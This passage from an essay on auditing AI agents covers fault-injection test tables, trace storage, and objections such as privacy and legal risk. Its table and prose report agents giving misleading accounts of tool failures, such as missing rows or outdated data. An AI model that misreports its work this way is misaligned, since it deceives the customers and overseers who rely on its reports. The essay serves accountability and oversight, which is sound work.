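| Half the rows missing | 300 | 150 | 54 | 96 | 27.0–37.5% |
| Outdated copy | 300 | 132 | 123 | 45 | 11.4–19.5% |
| No fault | 300 | 291 | 6 | 3 | 0.3–2.9% |

The ranges use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. For the timeouts, it gives a slightly higher limit than the 3/n rule, which sets only an upper bound. The row with no fault shows how often the agent wrongly reports a failure. A summary for an agent that can make payments would also need columns for duplicate payments and for attempts to get around a refusal.

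A single overall score would hide most of the differences between types of fault. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the best model's top three answers included the right fault in 34% of cases, but that average combines 24 of 25 for tool errors with 4 of 25 for corrupted data. Publishing the counts also lets readers judge the uncertainty, since 4 of 25 is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 35%.

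Below the table, the summary should give the date of the test, the exact versions of the model, prompt, tools and harness, and who chose the faults and graded the answers. It should also list the events that make the results out of date:

- a change to any of those versions, including an update by the model's provider
- a new data source, or a new limit or format in an existing one
- a change in what the agent may access or do
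- a failure in live use of a type that the table doesn't cover
- a rate of misleading answers in live use that falls outside the range in the table

The customer should be able to ask for more detail about particular rows. Nian and colleagues propose a short standard form called the Auditability Card. It includes a question about what happens when logs are missing, redacted or detached from the system that produced them. A company could answer by stating how many live runs have incomplete records.

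Outsiders can rarely find such information. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed traces, four clearly showed independent checks of the agent's work, and two clearly showed ways to recover from a bad action. They deliberately chose detailed documents, so typical ones may show less, although companies may have controls that they don't publish.

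### Objections

The most obvious objection to storing traces is the cost, which depends on the kind of storage. Half the traces in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues were longer than 108,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. At about four characters per token, 10,000 traces of that length a day would fill roughly 1.6 terabytes a year. Basic cloud storage for this much data costs tens of dollars a month, but monitoring services charge far more for data that they index.

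Reading the traces costs more than storing them. The best model cost $16.45 to run on all 275 full traces and $1.91 on a version with one short line per span. It did about equally well on both. At those prices, reading 10,000 runs a day would cost about $600 with full traces and $70 with the short version. A company can therefore store the full text cheaply and have software read the short version. Comparing an expected count with a received one needs no language model. A company could find out which fields it can do without by copying the method of *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), which removes one kind of information at a time and measures which diagnoses are still possible.

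Personal data is a more serious problem, because invoices contain names and bank details. But a reviewer could detect the missing invoices from the counts and the agent's message alone. The company can keep the counts for years and the invoices for a shorter time in restricted storage, subject to any legal minimum such as the AI Act's six months. It should mark anything it redacts from the log, so that reviewers don't mistake the redaction for a fault in the tool.

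If the company keeps a fingerprint of a response it deletes, it could later prove whether someone else's copy is genuine. An ordinary fingerprint of a salary offers little privacy, though, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of all plausible salaries and look for a match. The company should therefore use a fingerprint that depends on a secret key. Even with a fingerprint, deleting the text may make a dispute about a single invoice impossible to settle. The log also covers the employees who use the agent, and Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised fears of surveillance and met resistance.

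Companies may also worry about trade secrets, since a full trace can reveal their prompts and methods. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for different readers, all linked to the same action. A customer could get a summary, while an auditor inspects the traces under a confidentiality agreement. The summary needs only the prompt's version number, not its text. But this works only if the auditor can pick rows of the summary at random and follow them back to the original runs, because otherwise the customer has to trust the company's summary.

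Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer. If the company sells its agent after recording 96 misleading answers in 300 trials, a customer's lawyer will want that table. But keeping no records is also risky, because the customer still has the agent's message, the accounting service may have its own log, and the company would have nothing to show that its agent handled most failures properly. In the US, courts can also penalise a company for destroying electronic records once it expects a lawsuit. Where no law requires it to look for failures, a company that expects few complaints may still be better off not looking, but customers can change that by demanding the summary before they buy.

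A company can design its tests to make its agents look good, for instance by using only timeouts. Zhang and colleagues took precautions that others could copy. They fixed the set of tasks in advance and used software to check that each fault had occurred. When one hadn't, they repaired the fault injection instead of dropping the case, since dropping cases could have left only the easy ones. They also removed every label that could have revealed the answer.

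A company could also cheat by rerunning individual trials until they came out well. When the researchers reran their best model, its first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy stayed within about a point. The company should therefore report every run, including repeats. Letting the customer or an auditor choose some of the faults, without telling the company in advance, would be a stronger safeguard than any of these.
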